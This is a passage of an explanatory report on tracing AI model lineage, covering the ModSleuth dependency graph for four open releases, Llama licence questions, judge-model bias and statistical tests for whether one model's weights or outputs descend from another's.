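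ModSleuth organizes model names in an "identity lattice". A technical report may mention "Olmo 3 32B" while a training script names an exact checkpoint. Merging the two names could be a mistake, but keeping them apart could split one model's record in two. The lattice has the model family at the top, partial descriptions such as size and training stage below it, and exact releases at the bottom. ModSleuth attaches each claim at the most specific level the evidence supports. For example, a dataset described as made "with Qwen3" stays linked to the Qwen3 family until another document gives the model's size.

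### Following the documents

ModSleuth starts with a release's official papers, model and dataset cards, code and blog posts. It lists every model and dataset they mention, works out which names refer to the same one, then reads everything again to record the links between them. It rejects links without supporting evidence and flags contradictions for a separate audit. A person reviews the cases the audit can't settle. Each upstream model or dataset can then be traced the same way. For instance, Olmo 3's documents may name the model that transcribed its scanned papers, but that model's training data will be described in someone else's documents.

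Training code or scripts were the only evidence for 23.5% of the 9,112 links in the full graph. Technical reports were the only evidence for another 30.5%, and Hugging Face cards for 7.3%. About a third of the links had evidence in more than one type of source, so an auditor who read only the cards could have found at most 40% of them. As an example of evidence found in code, the script for tuning Olmo 3 Instruct 32B with DPO lists datasets whose filenames show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o helped produce them.

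The researchers compared ModSleuth with general-purpose AI systems given one detailed prompt per release. They counted only links that a separate AI check marked as verified.

| System | Olmo 3 | Nemotron 3 Super | DR Tulu | SmolLM3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 37 | 70 | 28 | 36 | 171 |
| Claude Code, one prompt | 91 | 78 | 37 | 69 | 275 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 87 | 75 | 44 | 77 | 283 |
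| GPT-5.5 Pro | 59 | 156 | 46 | 53 | 314 |
| ModSleuth | 305 | 613 | 44 | 98 | 1,060 |

Nearly all of ModSleuth's advantage comes from Olmo 3 and Nemotron, which have enormous amounts of documentation. On DR Tulu, GPT-5.5 Pro found slightly more than ModSleuth. The comparison also leaves out a method many auditors would use, working through the documents with a general-purpose agent and repeatedly asking it questions.

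### Few of the links are copied weights

ModSleuth found some links upstream of one release while it was investigating another. Including these brings the total for the four releases to 1,654.

| How the upstream model or dataset was used | Links |
|---|---:|
| Training data | 813 |
| Generating, filtering or otherwise processing data | 350 |
| Copied weights | 28 |
| Evaluation and trial runs | 360 |
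| Methods borrowed from earlier work | 103 |

A family tree based on weights would contain only the 28 links in the third row. Most of the 350 processing links lead to models. Olmo 3 has 85 of these, compared with four links for copied weights, and the longest chains behind it are eight hops long.

These link counts don't measure influence. DR Tulu has only three links for copied weights, but it started from Qwen3-8B and inherited everything that model had learned. A filter that removed a few bad examples counts as much as that starting model. Computing time is another rough guide to how much work upstream models do. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating synthetic data and filtering prompts for the Olmo 3 family took about 4.9 million GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues' estimate for training the 32-billion-parameter model comes to about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The two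 figures are for different chips and cover different parts of the project, but running other models was evidently a large part of the work.

Between 75% and 82% of each release's links lead outside the organization that made it. Public benchmarks probably raise that share, since developers rarely write their own. Olmo 3's share is higher when only models are counted, with 90 links to other organizations' models and 13 to Ai2's.

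### Claude's answers in DR Tulu

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) names GPT-5 in its main text as the teacher that wrote examples of how to search, reason and answer for SFT. According to an appendix, 1,000 of the roughly 16,000 examples came from another source, Ai2 ScholarQA.

ScholarQA is an application that answers scientific questions by sending prompts to another developer's model. ModSleuth followed the reference to ScholarQA's documentation and found that its default model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude therefore helped to train DR Tulu, although the description of the training data doesn't mention Claude. The DR Tulu paper does label ScholarQA "Claude Sonnet" in a table of results, where ScholarQA appears as a competing system.

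The exact version of Claude Sonnet is less certain than ModSleuth's chain suggests. infoDOCKET's *New Experimental AI-Based Research Tool for Literature Reviews* (2025) reproduces the launch announcement, which lists the model as Claude Sonnet 3.5. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, tested both 3.5 and 3.7 and were using 3.7 by the time they wrote the paper. Ai2's page for the software package lists 3.7 as the default but includes a sample configuration with 3.5. These documents aren't enough to identify which version wrote the 1,000 examples without knowing when ScholarQA produced them.

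The old ScholarQA answers make up about 6% of the examples and, because they are long, about 11% of the words. Some of those words are search queries that GPT-4.1 invented, one for each section of an answer. The team added them because it wanted DR Tulu to search repeatedly, whereas ScholarQA gathers all its sources before writing.

OpenAI's models had an even less visible role in the next stage, reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 wrote criteria for a good answer to each question, and GPT-4.1-mini judged how well DR Tulu's attempts met them. (According to the appendix, GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the initial criteria.) The main part of the reward was:

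S(x, y) = Σ wₖ J(rₖ, y) / Σ wₖ⁺

Here x is the question, y is the answer, rₖ is one criterion and wₖ is its weight. J is the judge's mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. During training, the model that wrote the criteria compared several of DR Tulu's answers and added new criteria to separate the good ones from the bad. The system kept the new criteria on which the answers' scores varied most, up to five for each question.

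Qwen3-8B with the team's search tools averaged 31.9 on four benchmarks. SFT raised the average to 53.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65.6. DR Tulu generated its own answers during reinforcement learning, so the second gain came from learning what the judge and its criteria rewarded, along with smaller rewards for searching, citing and formatting. Searching the SFT examples for GPT-4.1's influence would miss what the model learned at this stage.

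### Llama's judgments in SmolLM3

SmolLM3's pretraining data includes FineMath, a collection of web pages about mathematics. Hugging Face used Meta's Llama to help choose which pages to keep, not to write them.

According to Hugging Face's *FineMath classifier*, Llama scored one million samples of web text from 0 to 5 on how useful they were for studying mathematics. Developers then trained a much smaller model to predict the scores, because running a large Llama model on billions of pages would cost too much. *SmolLM2* (2025), the paper that introduced FineMath, reports that the small classifier and the removal of duplicates and non-English pages reduced the initial 6.5 trillion tokens to 34 billion, or about half a percent.

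The team applied the same filter to InfiMM-WebMath, an existing collection of mathematical pages. Models trained on the strictest selection did better than models trained on the original collection, but the gain levelled off after about ten passes over the smaller dataset.

ModSleuth's chain runs from Llama-3-70B-Instruct through the scores, the classifier and FineMath to SmolLM3, but its first link may be wrong. The classifier's card names Llama 3, but both the dataset's card (Hugging Face's *FineMath*) and the SmolLM2 paper name Llama 3.1. For Stack-Edu, a set of programming files that Hugging Face filtered in a similar way, the SmolLM2 paper names Llama 3, while Hugging Face's *stack edu classifier cpp* names Llama 3.1.

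#### Does Llama's licence reach SmolLM3?

The version number matters because Meta changed the terms. The Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's output to "improve any other large language model" outside the Llama 3 family. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta interprets this more broadly, as a ban on training any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise". FineMath's classifier has only 118 million parameters and produces a score instead of text, so it may be allowed under the licence's wording but not under Meta's interpretation.

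With Llama 3.1, Meta began to allow developers to train other AI models on Llama's outputs, on one condition. Anyone who uses the outputs to create or improve a model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. *Llama 3 versus Llama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) marks up the two texts and shows that the naming rule now covers outputs as well as the model itself. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same rule.

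Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether Llama's scores, used to train a classifier, count as outputs used to improve SmolLM3. The argument seems stronger for the classifier, which learned directly from the scores, than for SmolLM3, which learned from the web pages that remained after filtering. It is stronger still for the instruction-tuned version of the earlier SmolLM2, because Llama 3.1 405B wrote about a million conversations for that project and smaller Llama models filtered them. Neither the classifier nor SmolLM2 has a name that starts with "Llama", though Hugging Face may have had separate permission.

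Hugging Face made the classifier, the dataset and the finished model, so it could have checked the terms. Other developers who download FineMath will find an open-data licence and a reference to Common Crawl's terms of use. They would have to read about how the dataset was made to learn that Llama was involved. NVIDIA also includes the classifier in a toolkit for preparing training data, so Llama's ratings of mathematics pages can influence datasets that contain nothing from FineMath.

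Some developers avoid the problem by replacing the upstream model. For three of Olmo 3's datasets, Ai2 followed published recipes for rewriting code and mathematics but used Qwen models, in at least one case in place of Llama. It also took data from NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron collection but kept only the reasoning examples that came from DeepSeek and Qwen. NVIDIA's *fineweb edu* describes the company's version of a popular classifier for educational web pages, trained on the same texts as the original but with scores from Mixtral. These substitutions also change which model's judgments shape the data, and a replacement can have its own terms.

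### Qwen as judge

Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers for Olmo 3 Think's preference tuning, then scored that model's chat answers during reinforcement learning. ModSleuth searched the training scripts and found that Qwen3 32B also scored answers from Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which are trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. It did this for prompts that had no solution a program could check.

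Qwen3 32B both supplied the answers that DPO moved Olmo 3 Think towards and judged the model's answers during reinforcement learning. If Qwen3 32B gives higher scores to answers that resemble its own, it may have rewarded the resemblance that DPO introduced. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version, scores for general answer quality rose throughout reinforcement learning. This shows that the model got better at producing answers its judges scored highly, but judges biased towards their own style would have produced a similar curve. Scoring the same answers with a judge from an unrelated model family would help test for this bias.

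Ai2 had used a different company's judge for the previous generation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following to create preference data. GPT-4 had rated the same four qualities for UltraFeedback.

For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA trained its own reward model, starting from the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. The training data included human preferences from HelpSteer3 and a selection of votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The reward model then scored Nemotron's answers during reinforcement learning. ModSleuth needed the Nemotron paper, the reward model's card and the preference data's card to trace these steps.

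Nemotron's reward model therefore contains Qwen's weights, but it passed on only scores, so comparing Nemotron's weights with Qwen's wouldn't reveal the connection. Training the reward model on human preferences may have replaced some of Qwen's original preferences, but ModSleuth's evidence doesn't show how many remain.

Qwen models also helped write and filter Nemotron's training data. Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote mathematics problems and solutions for one dataset, and Qwen3-30B-A3B rephrased and translated web pages for another. A small Qwen model helped remove test questions from Nemotron data by measuring how closely each example resembled problems in four coding benchmarks. Any reworded test question that the model failed to match would have stayed in the data.

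### Benchmarks on both sides

ModSleuth also found many cases where developers trained a model on material related to a benchmark and later reported its score on that benchmark. For one of Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning datasets, Ai2 took some of the prompt constraints from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit. Ai2 then evaluated Olmo 3 on IFEval.

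GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has a separate training portion that anyone may use, and Ai2 included it in OLMo 2's training data. This is different from training on the test questions, as happened when UltraFeedback included TruthfulQA. Still, a model trained on a test's format will probably score higher than an equally capable model that wasn't, and removing exact copies of the test questions doesn't remove that advantage.

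NVIDIA used data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, in reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Super, and then reported the benchmark as a headline result. Another NVIDIA team, working on Nemotron-Cascade, removed every supervised example from any software project that appears in the benchmark. This is a much stricter precaution than deleting matching text, because a model can learn a project's conventions from bugs that aren't in the test. Comparing the two models' scores without accounting for this difference could easily mislead a reader.

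Across the graph, GSM8K has 25 links as an evaluation and 43 on the training side. The mathematics benchmark MATH has 31 and 30, and the science benchmark GPQA has 45 and 9. Some of the training-side links may be harmless or even reassuring, because ModSleuth's labels for operations on training data include `decontaminated_against`, which records that a developer checked the data for a benchmark's questions.

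### The same few models, again and again

Qwen models were used directly in training or preparing 167 of the models and datasets in the graph, Llama models in 157, DeepSeek models in 81 and GPT-4 in 65. The individual model most often used to generate, filter, rewrite or judge data was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 70 uses, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 43 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 36. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 each had just over 30.

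Developers who seem independent may therefore share a teacher or a judge. SmolLM3 and Nemotron have different makers and weights, but a systematic error in a popular Qwen model could affect the data behind both. An auditor who learns of such an error can use a graph like this to list the affected datasets in one query, a list that no model card would provide.

The rankings come from documents connected to only four releases, though, and Nemotron alone accounts for more than half of the verified links, so NVIDIA's preferences could strongly affect which models rank highest. A sample with more Chinese developers, or more hobbyists' models, might produce quite different rankings.

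### What "verified" means

Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to list every dependency by hand to measure how many ModSleuth missed. After many hours on a single model, they still didn't have a reasonably complete list. Their evaluation therefore counts confirmed dependencies but doesn't estimate what share of the total ModSleuth found.

Claude did both the searching and the checking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the cited evidence for the 1,060 links, looked for other sources and marked each link as verified, refuted or unclear. Claude Opus 4.7 checked the wider set. The researchers acknowledge that models from one family may make the same mistakes. The number of links reported as verified is also suspicious, because it equals the number of upstream links. The graph has 9,112 links, and 7,458 of them aren't upstream of any of the four releases, which leaves 1,654. Either the checker accepted every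 upstream link, or the researchers had already removed the ones that failed.

Even a perfect checker would confirm only that a document supports a link. The classifier card names Llama 3, so a check against that card would pass, although two other documents name Llama 3.1. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, such as finding out whether Llama was involved, but it could decide a licensing question if the licence changed between versions. An auditor should treat ModSleuth's results as good leads and read the original documents before making an accusation.

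The system also can't find what developers never disclosed, so a model looks more dependent on other models when its developers disclose more. Nemotron 3 Super has 465 known ancestors, while DR Tulu has 17. DR Tulu's developers published their data and code, but they started from Qwen3-8B, whose developers disclose far less about its training. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* quotes Ai2's promise to release every "dependency used to build" Olmo 3, but the RL-Zero cards don't mention that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct had rewritten code earlier in the chain.

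Adhikesaven and colleagues warn readers not to compare models by how many dependencies they appear to have. A buyer who chose the model with the fewest would favour developers who publish the least. Composer 2, for example, would appear to have very few because Cursor never named its training datasets. Finding teacher models that a developer has not declared requires tests on the developer's models themselves.

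## Testing whether one model descends from another

If the documents don't name a parent, an auditor can test the model itself for inherited weights, though such tests give only inferred evidence. They work because fine-tuning starts from the parent's finished weights and usually changes each one only slightly. Pretraining starts from random weights, and two runs that start from different random weights end with very different ones, even with the same data and settings. This is partly because the hidden units in each layer, which each compute a small feature of the text, have no natural order. A unit that responds to dates might be number 12 in one model and number 9,041 in another. In a fine-tuned version of the first model, unit 12 tends to still respond to dates.

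Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared models from seven families by the cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 when two sets of weights are identical up to scale and about 0 when they have nothing in common. Related models averaged 0.906 and unrelated ones 0.034. But in a separate test, the similarity almost disappeared when pruning had removed whole parts of a model, so a low score doesn't rule out descent.

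Publishers can also plant a watermark in a model before release, but ordinary modifications can make some watermarks undetectable, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Watermarking can't help with models that are already public. The tests below rely on traces that nobody left on purpose.

### Exact tests on weights

To interpret a similarity score, an auditor needs to know how similar two unrelated models would be. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to calculate this baseline without training any new models. Their test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the two models started from separate random initializations. Models that did so count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's answers.

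The method uses the arbitrary order of the hidden units. Renumbering the units in a layer doesn't change the model's answers, as long as each unit keeps its own weights. Ordinary training treats all the units alike, so it could just as easily have produced any of the renumbered versions. To compare models A and B, the tester does the following:

1. Measure the similarity between A and B.
2. Make T copies of A with the hidden units shuffled, and measure how similar each copy is to B.
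3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the real A is, and calculate p = (1 + count) / (T + 1).

If A and B are unrelated, the real A is statistically no different from its shuffled copies, so its rank among them is random. If B came from A, their units line up, and shuffling A's units destroys the match. The p-value is exact, so a 1% threshold gives false alarms on 1% of unrelated pairs, regardless of what data the developers used or how B's developer trained it.

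With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version. It pairs each unit in A with the most similar available unit in B, then checks whether the pairs follow the original numbering. Standard formulas convert each layer's result into a p-value and combine the p-values across layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. The tests identified all 69 related pairs, and the faster version gave p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, which was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of Llama 2's own training. In a smaller test of 70-billion-parameter models, they confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2. Meta's own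 Llama 3.1 70B showed no sign of having started from the same random weights as Llama 2 70B, so a shared family name isn't evidence of inherited weights.

#### When someone has disguised the copy

The exact test may miss a copy that someone has disguised, and it can't compare models with different architectures. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test for these cases. In the models they studied, each hidden unit multiplies two signals. The test pairs units in one model with units in the other, once using the first signal and once using the second, then checks whether the two sets of pairs agree. For unrelated models, the pairs should agree only by chance.

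The researchers can't prove that this version's p-values are exact. But on the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be, and on the related pairs they were practically zero. The researchers also rebuilt each of one derivative's 32 layers from scratch, one layer at a time, and the test still worked.

To check for false alarms, they also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. They ran four tests at four points in training, and the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable among that many results. But the models had been trained on only 18 billion tokens by then, a tiny fraction of a normal pretraining run, so this is limited evidence that the tests would avoid false alarms on finished models.

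The second test can also find the parts that two models share. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Zhu and colleagues compared weights and found that StripedHyena probably shared its embedding layer and some other components with Mistral 7B, although the two models have different designs.

Merged models need another approach because they have several parents. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, relies on the fact that most merging methods are close to weighted averages. It samples the weights at fixed positions to make a fingerprint, a compact set of measurements for comparing models. If a merge is 60% model A and 40% model B, its fingerprint is approximately 0.6 times A's plus 0.4 times B's, so the tool can solve for the proportions. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full download might be 15 gigabytes, and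 it can leave a case undecided. Bin Adil and Aamir used it to infer a public family graph of 55 models.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026, the networking company Cisco released Model Provenance Kit, a free program that compares two models or searches for one model's closest relatives. The accuracy figures here come from Cisco itself.

The kit first compares the models' configuration files. Cisco's launch post says identical architectures are enough to classify two models as related, but it also warns that unrelated models often share an architecture. The kit correctly separated Llama 2 from an independent model with the same architecture, so it evidently doesn't treat every such match as conclusive.

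When the configuration is ambiguous, the kit examines five features of the weights:

- the geometric relationships between the token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words and parts of words;
- the sizes of those embeddings;
- the small normalization layers, which change little in fine-tuning;
- the distribution of weight sizes from the first layer to the last;
- direct similarity between samples of corresponding weights.

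It combines these into a score from 0 to 1. It leaves out the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because independent models such as StableLM and Pythia use the same one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The kit got four of the 111 wrong. These involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a much narrower one with four layers, or rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialist field. Cisco describes the weights for combining the five features as "empirically calibrated" but doesn't say whether it calibrated them on the same pairs. If it did, the error rate on new models would probably be higher.

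Cisco also defines descent more broadly than Zhu and colleagues do. Its definition includes formal distillation, so two models could be related under Cisco's definition and independent under theirs. Any quoted result from one of these tools should therefore include the definition used.

The search mode can find only models in Cisco's reference database. The database had about 150 base models from more than 45 families at launch and 184 by August, compared with nearly three million repositories on the Hub. If a model's true parent is missing from the database, the kit can at most find another relative.

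The results of such a search can be indirect. In *Models don't have passports*, a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Qwen weights. For each of 22 Qwen-based models, they found the 15 most similar models in the catalogue. On average, 20.9% of these were Qwen models, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalogue. For six Nemotron models built from Llama, the share was zero.

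The 20.9% looks low for models that started as Qwen. Other Nemotron models with Qwen ancestry, which the study counts as NVIDIA's, probably took many of the 15 places. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate further, since it doesn't prove descent.

### Comparing answers

If a model's weights are secret, as Composer 2's are, an outsider can still check whether its answers agree unusually often with those of a suspected parent.

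Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model descends from another by giving both models short, random prompts. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would give the same next word. For each prompt they record only the next token from each model, then calculate how often the two models agree.

The test also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, because no fixed rate of agreement indicates descent. The controls are similar in purpose to the candidate parent but are known not to be the suspect's ancestors. The test indicates descent only if the candidate agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

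Suppose the publisher of `helper-7b-dpo`, the model from the earlier sections, left its parent blank, and an auditor suspects `open-7b-chat`. The auditor sends 1,000 prompts to both models and to three controls. **All the numbers in this example are illustrative.**

| Model | Same next token as `helper-7b-dpo` | z | p-value | Required p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| `open-7b-chat` | 460 | | | |
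| Control A | 310 | 6.9 | under 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Control B | 290 | 7.9 | under 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Control C | 240 | 10.3 | under 0.001 | 0.017 |

For each control, z measures the gap in agreement relative to the variation that chance would produce:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

Here μ is the candidate's rate of agreement, μᵢ is the control's, m is the average of the two, and T is the number of prompts. For control A, the gap is 0.46 − 0.31 = 0.15 and the denominator is about 0.022, which gives 6.9. The required p-values differ because of the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm from rising with the number of comparisons. The candidate passes the comparison with all three controls, so the test is positive for descent.

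Suppose control A's developer had trained it on much the same data as `open-7b-chat`, and it agreed with the suspect on 430 prompts. The p-value for that comparison would rise to about 0.09, and the test would no longer indicate descent. With 3,000 prompts and the same rates of agreement, the p-value would fall to about 0.01, and the test would indicate descent again. A larger sample can detect smaller differences, but a small difference may have a cause other than descent.

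Experiments on over 600 models from the Hub showed the same trade-off. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the reported parents were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true ones. On the larger of two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of true parents found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of reported parents that were correct from 95% to 92%. Choosing more informative prompts gave similar accuracy with only 500.

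The choice of controls mattered more. When Nikolić and colleagues chose four controls at random for the larger collection, fewer than one in ten reported parents were correct, because a general chatbot is a poor control for a specialist medical or coding model. All the models tested had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to a model as large as Composer 2.

Agreement can also come from similar training data. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of two independently trained models than to those of Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2. Some Pythia models share their data and training recipe but not their weights, which makes them useful for calibrating a test. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses them, along with other documented relationships among 32 models, to show how much similarity to expect without shared weights.

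### Testing for the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, which looks for traces of the order of the suspected ancestor's training examples. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning.

The tester samples the ancestor's training examples, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and calculates the rank correlation between those probabilities and the examples' positions in the original run. An unrelated model might assign higher probabilities to some examples than to others, but those probabilities don't depend on the random order in which the ancestor saw them. The p-value is therefore exact, as in Zhu and colleagues' first test. Some texts are easier for every model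 to predict, so subtracting the probabilities from an independent model removes some of the noise.

The correlations were small, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but the large sample made them clearly detectable. Across more than 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo models, p was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. In the three weakest cases, all small Pythia derivatives, fine-tuning had made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

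The test also exposed a documentation error. According to its card, `pythia-2.8b-deduped`, a model researchers often use to study training, was trained on data with the duplicates removed. But the model's probabilities followed the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

The tester must have the ancestor's training examples and know their order, which the ancestor's developer must have shuffled. The tester also needs the suspect's token probabilities, or enough of its answers to estimate them. Few outsiders will have all this, because most developers keep their pretraining data secret. The ancestor's developer can run the test privately. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer could then let others check the result by disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

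A variant needs only text, not access to the model that wrote it. One version needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred, but the tester has to retrain part of the ancestor on reshuffled data.

### Which model came first?

Most similarity measures give the same result in both directions. Zhu and colleagues' test shows that Miqu and Llama 2 are related, but we know which came first from their release dates. Upload dates on the Hub are less helpful when someone publishes an old model late or reposts a copy. Two models can also be siblings, with neither descended from the other.

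*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer the direction of descent between two models from their weights, by checking which one looks more like a parent of other models. The paper reports that the signal survives added noise and light pruning.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, presented a method at the USENIX Security conference that aims to separate parents from more distant ancestors. Despite the title, it produces inferred evidence, since nobody records anything during training. The method builds a third model from the difference between the supposed parent and child:

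θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the parent and child, and θ₀ is the parent's starting point. The third model is supposed to contain what fine-tuning changed or removed. The tester gives all three models the same questions or images, and a small neural network turns each model's responses into a list of numbers. Another network combines the lists for the child and the third model. If the child came from this parent, the combination should closely match the parent's list. The researchers trained both networks on pairs with known relationships.

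In families of small image classifiers, similarity scores clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 for true parents, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.20 or less for unrelated models. For language models, the method detected 97% of true relationships in a Llama 3.1 family and 99% in a Qwen 2.5 family, and wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of unrelated pairs as related. The two families together had fewer than 80 derivatives.

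The method requires the weights of both models, which are available for public models, and trustworthy information about the parent's starting point. Meta's initial random weights for Llama 3.1 weren't available, so Shang and colleagues used the published base model as the starting point and its first generation of fine-tunes as the parents. The method's accuracy on language models fell sharply after heavy pruning, though such pruning also badly damaged the models.

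#### Rebuilding a family tree

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-Edge, a method published in November that is meant to reconstruct a whole family tree of models without using their weights. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability the model gives to that task's training examples, and that models derived from it inherit much of this increase.

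For each possible parent and child, the method measures the change in average log-probability on every task. A true parent should differ from its child by one large increase, for the task in the latest round of fine-tuning, and almost nothing else. The score for each possible link is:

s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes, and δ_min is the lowest. An algorithm then picks the tree with the highest total score.

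Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, raising its mathematics score by 0.5, then fine-tunes the result on translation, raising its translation score by 0.3. The final model differs from the mathematics model only on translation, so that link scores 0.3. It differs from the base model on both tasks, so that link scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The method therefore correctly picks the mathematics model as the parent. If the final model were tested as the parent of the mathematics model, the translation score would drop by 0.3 and the link would score −0.3, which is how the method finds the direction of descent.

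However, if the mathematics training had raised that score by 0.7, the link from the base would score 0.4, higher than the link from the true parent. The formula can therefore rank a grandparent above the parent when one round of fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace than the next.

Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. With the actual training examples, TRACE-Edge matched 74.0% of models to the right parent. A simpler method, TRACE-Set, reached 83.7%, but it needs a threshold tuned on other trees. With different examples from the same tasks, accuracy fell to 55.8% for TRACE-Edge and 50.0% for TRACE-Set. With these substitute examples, TRACE-Edge found only 23.3% of parents on trees that started from Llama 3.1 8B, less than the 33.3% expected from guessing that every model came directly from the base.

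These trees were also much tidier than real ones. The method assumes that the tester knows the base model and every fine-tuning task, that no intermediate model is missing, and that nobody merged any models. An auditor could rarely be sure of all four conditions on the Hub.

For comparison, the researchers linked the models by the distance between their weights. This recovered every parent-child link in every tree but didn't show which model in each pair was the parent. With open-weight models, an auditor should compare the weights first, then use probabilities or dates to work out which model is the parent.

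### False matches and evasion

A false match can do harm, since a company might threaten legal action over it. *AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes a fingerprint based on how a model distributes its attention across a text, warns of unjustified accusations against honest developers and recommends human review.

Several fingerprints compare models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it reads a text. The usual similarity measure, CKA, can be misleadingly high when there are few texts and many numbers per text. Tang and colleagues found that two sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples of 8,192 numbers, scored 0.976 out of 1. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001, but unrelated language models still averaged 0.69, probably because training on similar text leads to similar internal activity.

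They then compared six fingerprints on 56 models, counting a similarity of 0.5 or more as a match. AttnDiff rejected only 28.6% of unrelated pairs, and another method, REEF, rejected none. A higher cutoff might have separated most of AttnDiff's related and unrelated pairs, which averaged 0.988 and 0.751 respectively. No cutoff would separate all of REEF's pairs, because it gave some unrelated pairs higher scores than some related ones.

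Tang and colleagues' own fingerprint, TrFP, measures how much each layer changes the model's internal activity. It correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs.

Many fingerprints have failed against deliberate evasion, a problem that *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless describes provenance tests as informative in many cases. Researchers report better results with newer methods. Tang and colleagues found that TrFP withstood fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and attacks designed to defeat it, and Zhu and colleagues designed their second test to work even when a model has been disguised.

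Those reports come from the methods' own inventors, who can test only the attacks they think of. TrFP's tests also assumed that the evader didn't know which texts the tester would use. A clear match is therefore more informative than a failure to find one, especially if the publisher had a reason to hide the parent.

### What a match leaves out

Even if a test proves that `helper-7b-dpo` descends from `open-7b-chat`, the auditor still doesn't know which 60,000 preference pairs the developer used. Notus and Zephyr, which differ mainly in their preference labels, would presumably get the same result in a test for a shared parent. The training-order test can connect a model to a particular dataset, as it did with Pythia, but only if the tester already has that dataset in its original order.

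Weight tests also miss judge models, and Chang and colleagues treat training data and judges separately from weight ancestry. In their weight comparison, the Nemotron models that NVIDIA trained from scratch were no closer to Qwen than the catalogue average (11.9% of neighbours against 12.0%). VAIL's comparison of the models' outputs found a connection, with Qwen models making up 20.4% of neighbours against 14.9% of its catalogue. Chang and colleagues suggest that training data or teachers could explain the difference, but they can't rule out that it comes from differences between the two catalogues and methods.

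The order of the steps is usually lost as well. A developer might fine-tune a model, merge it with another and then run DPO, or merge first and do the rest later. The published weights contain only the combined result, so comparing them with the parent measures the total change. TRACE-Edge can separate the rounds of fine-tuning only if the intermediate models are available to test.

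## Identifying an undisclosed teacher model

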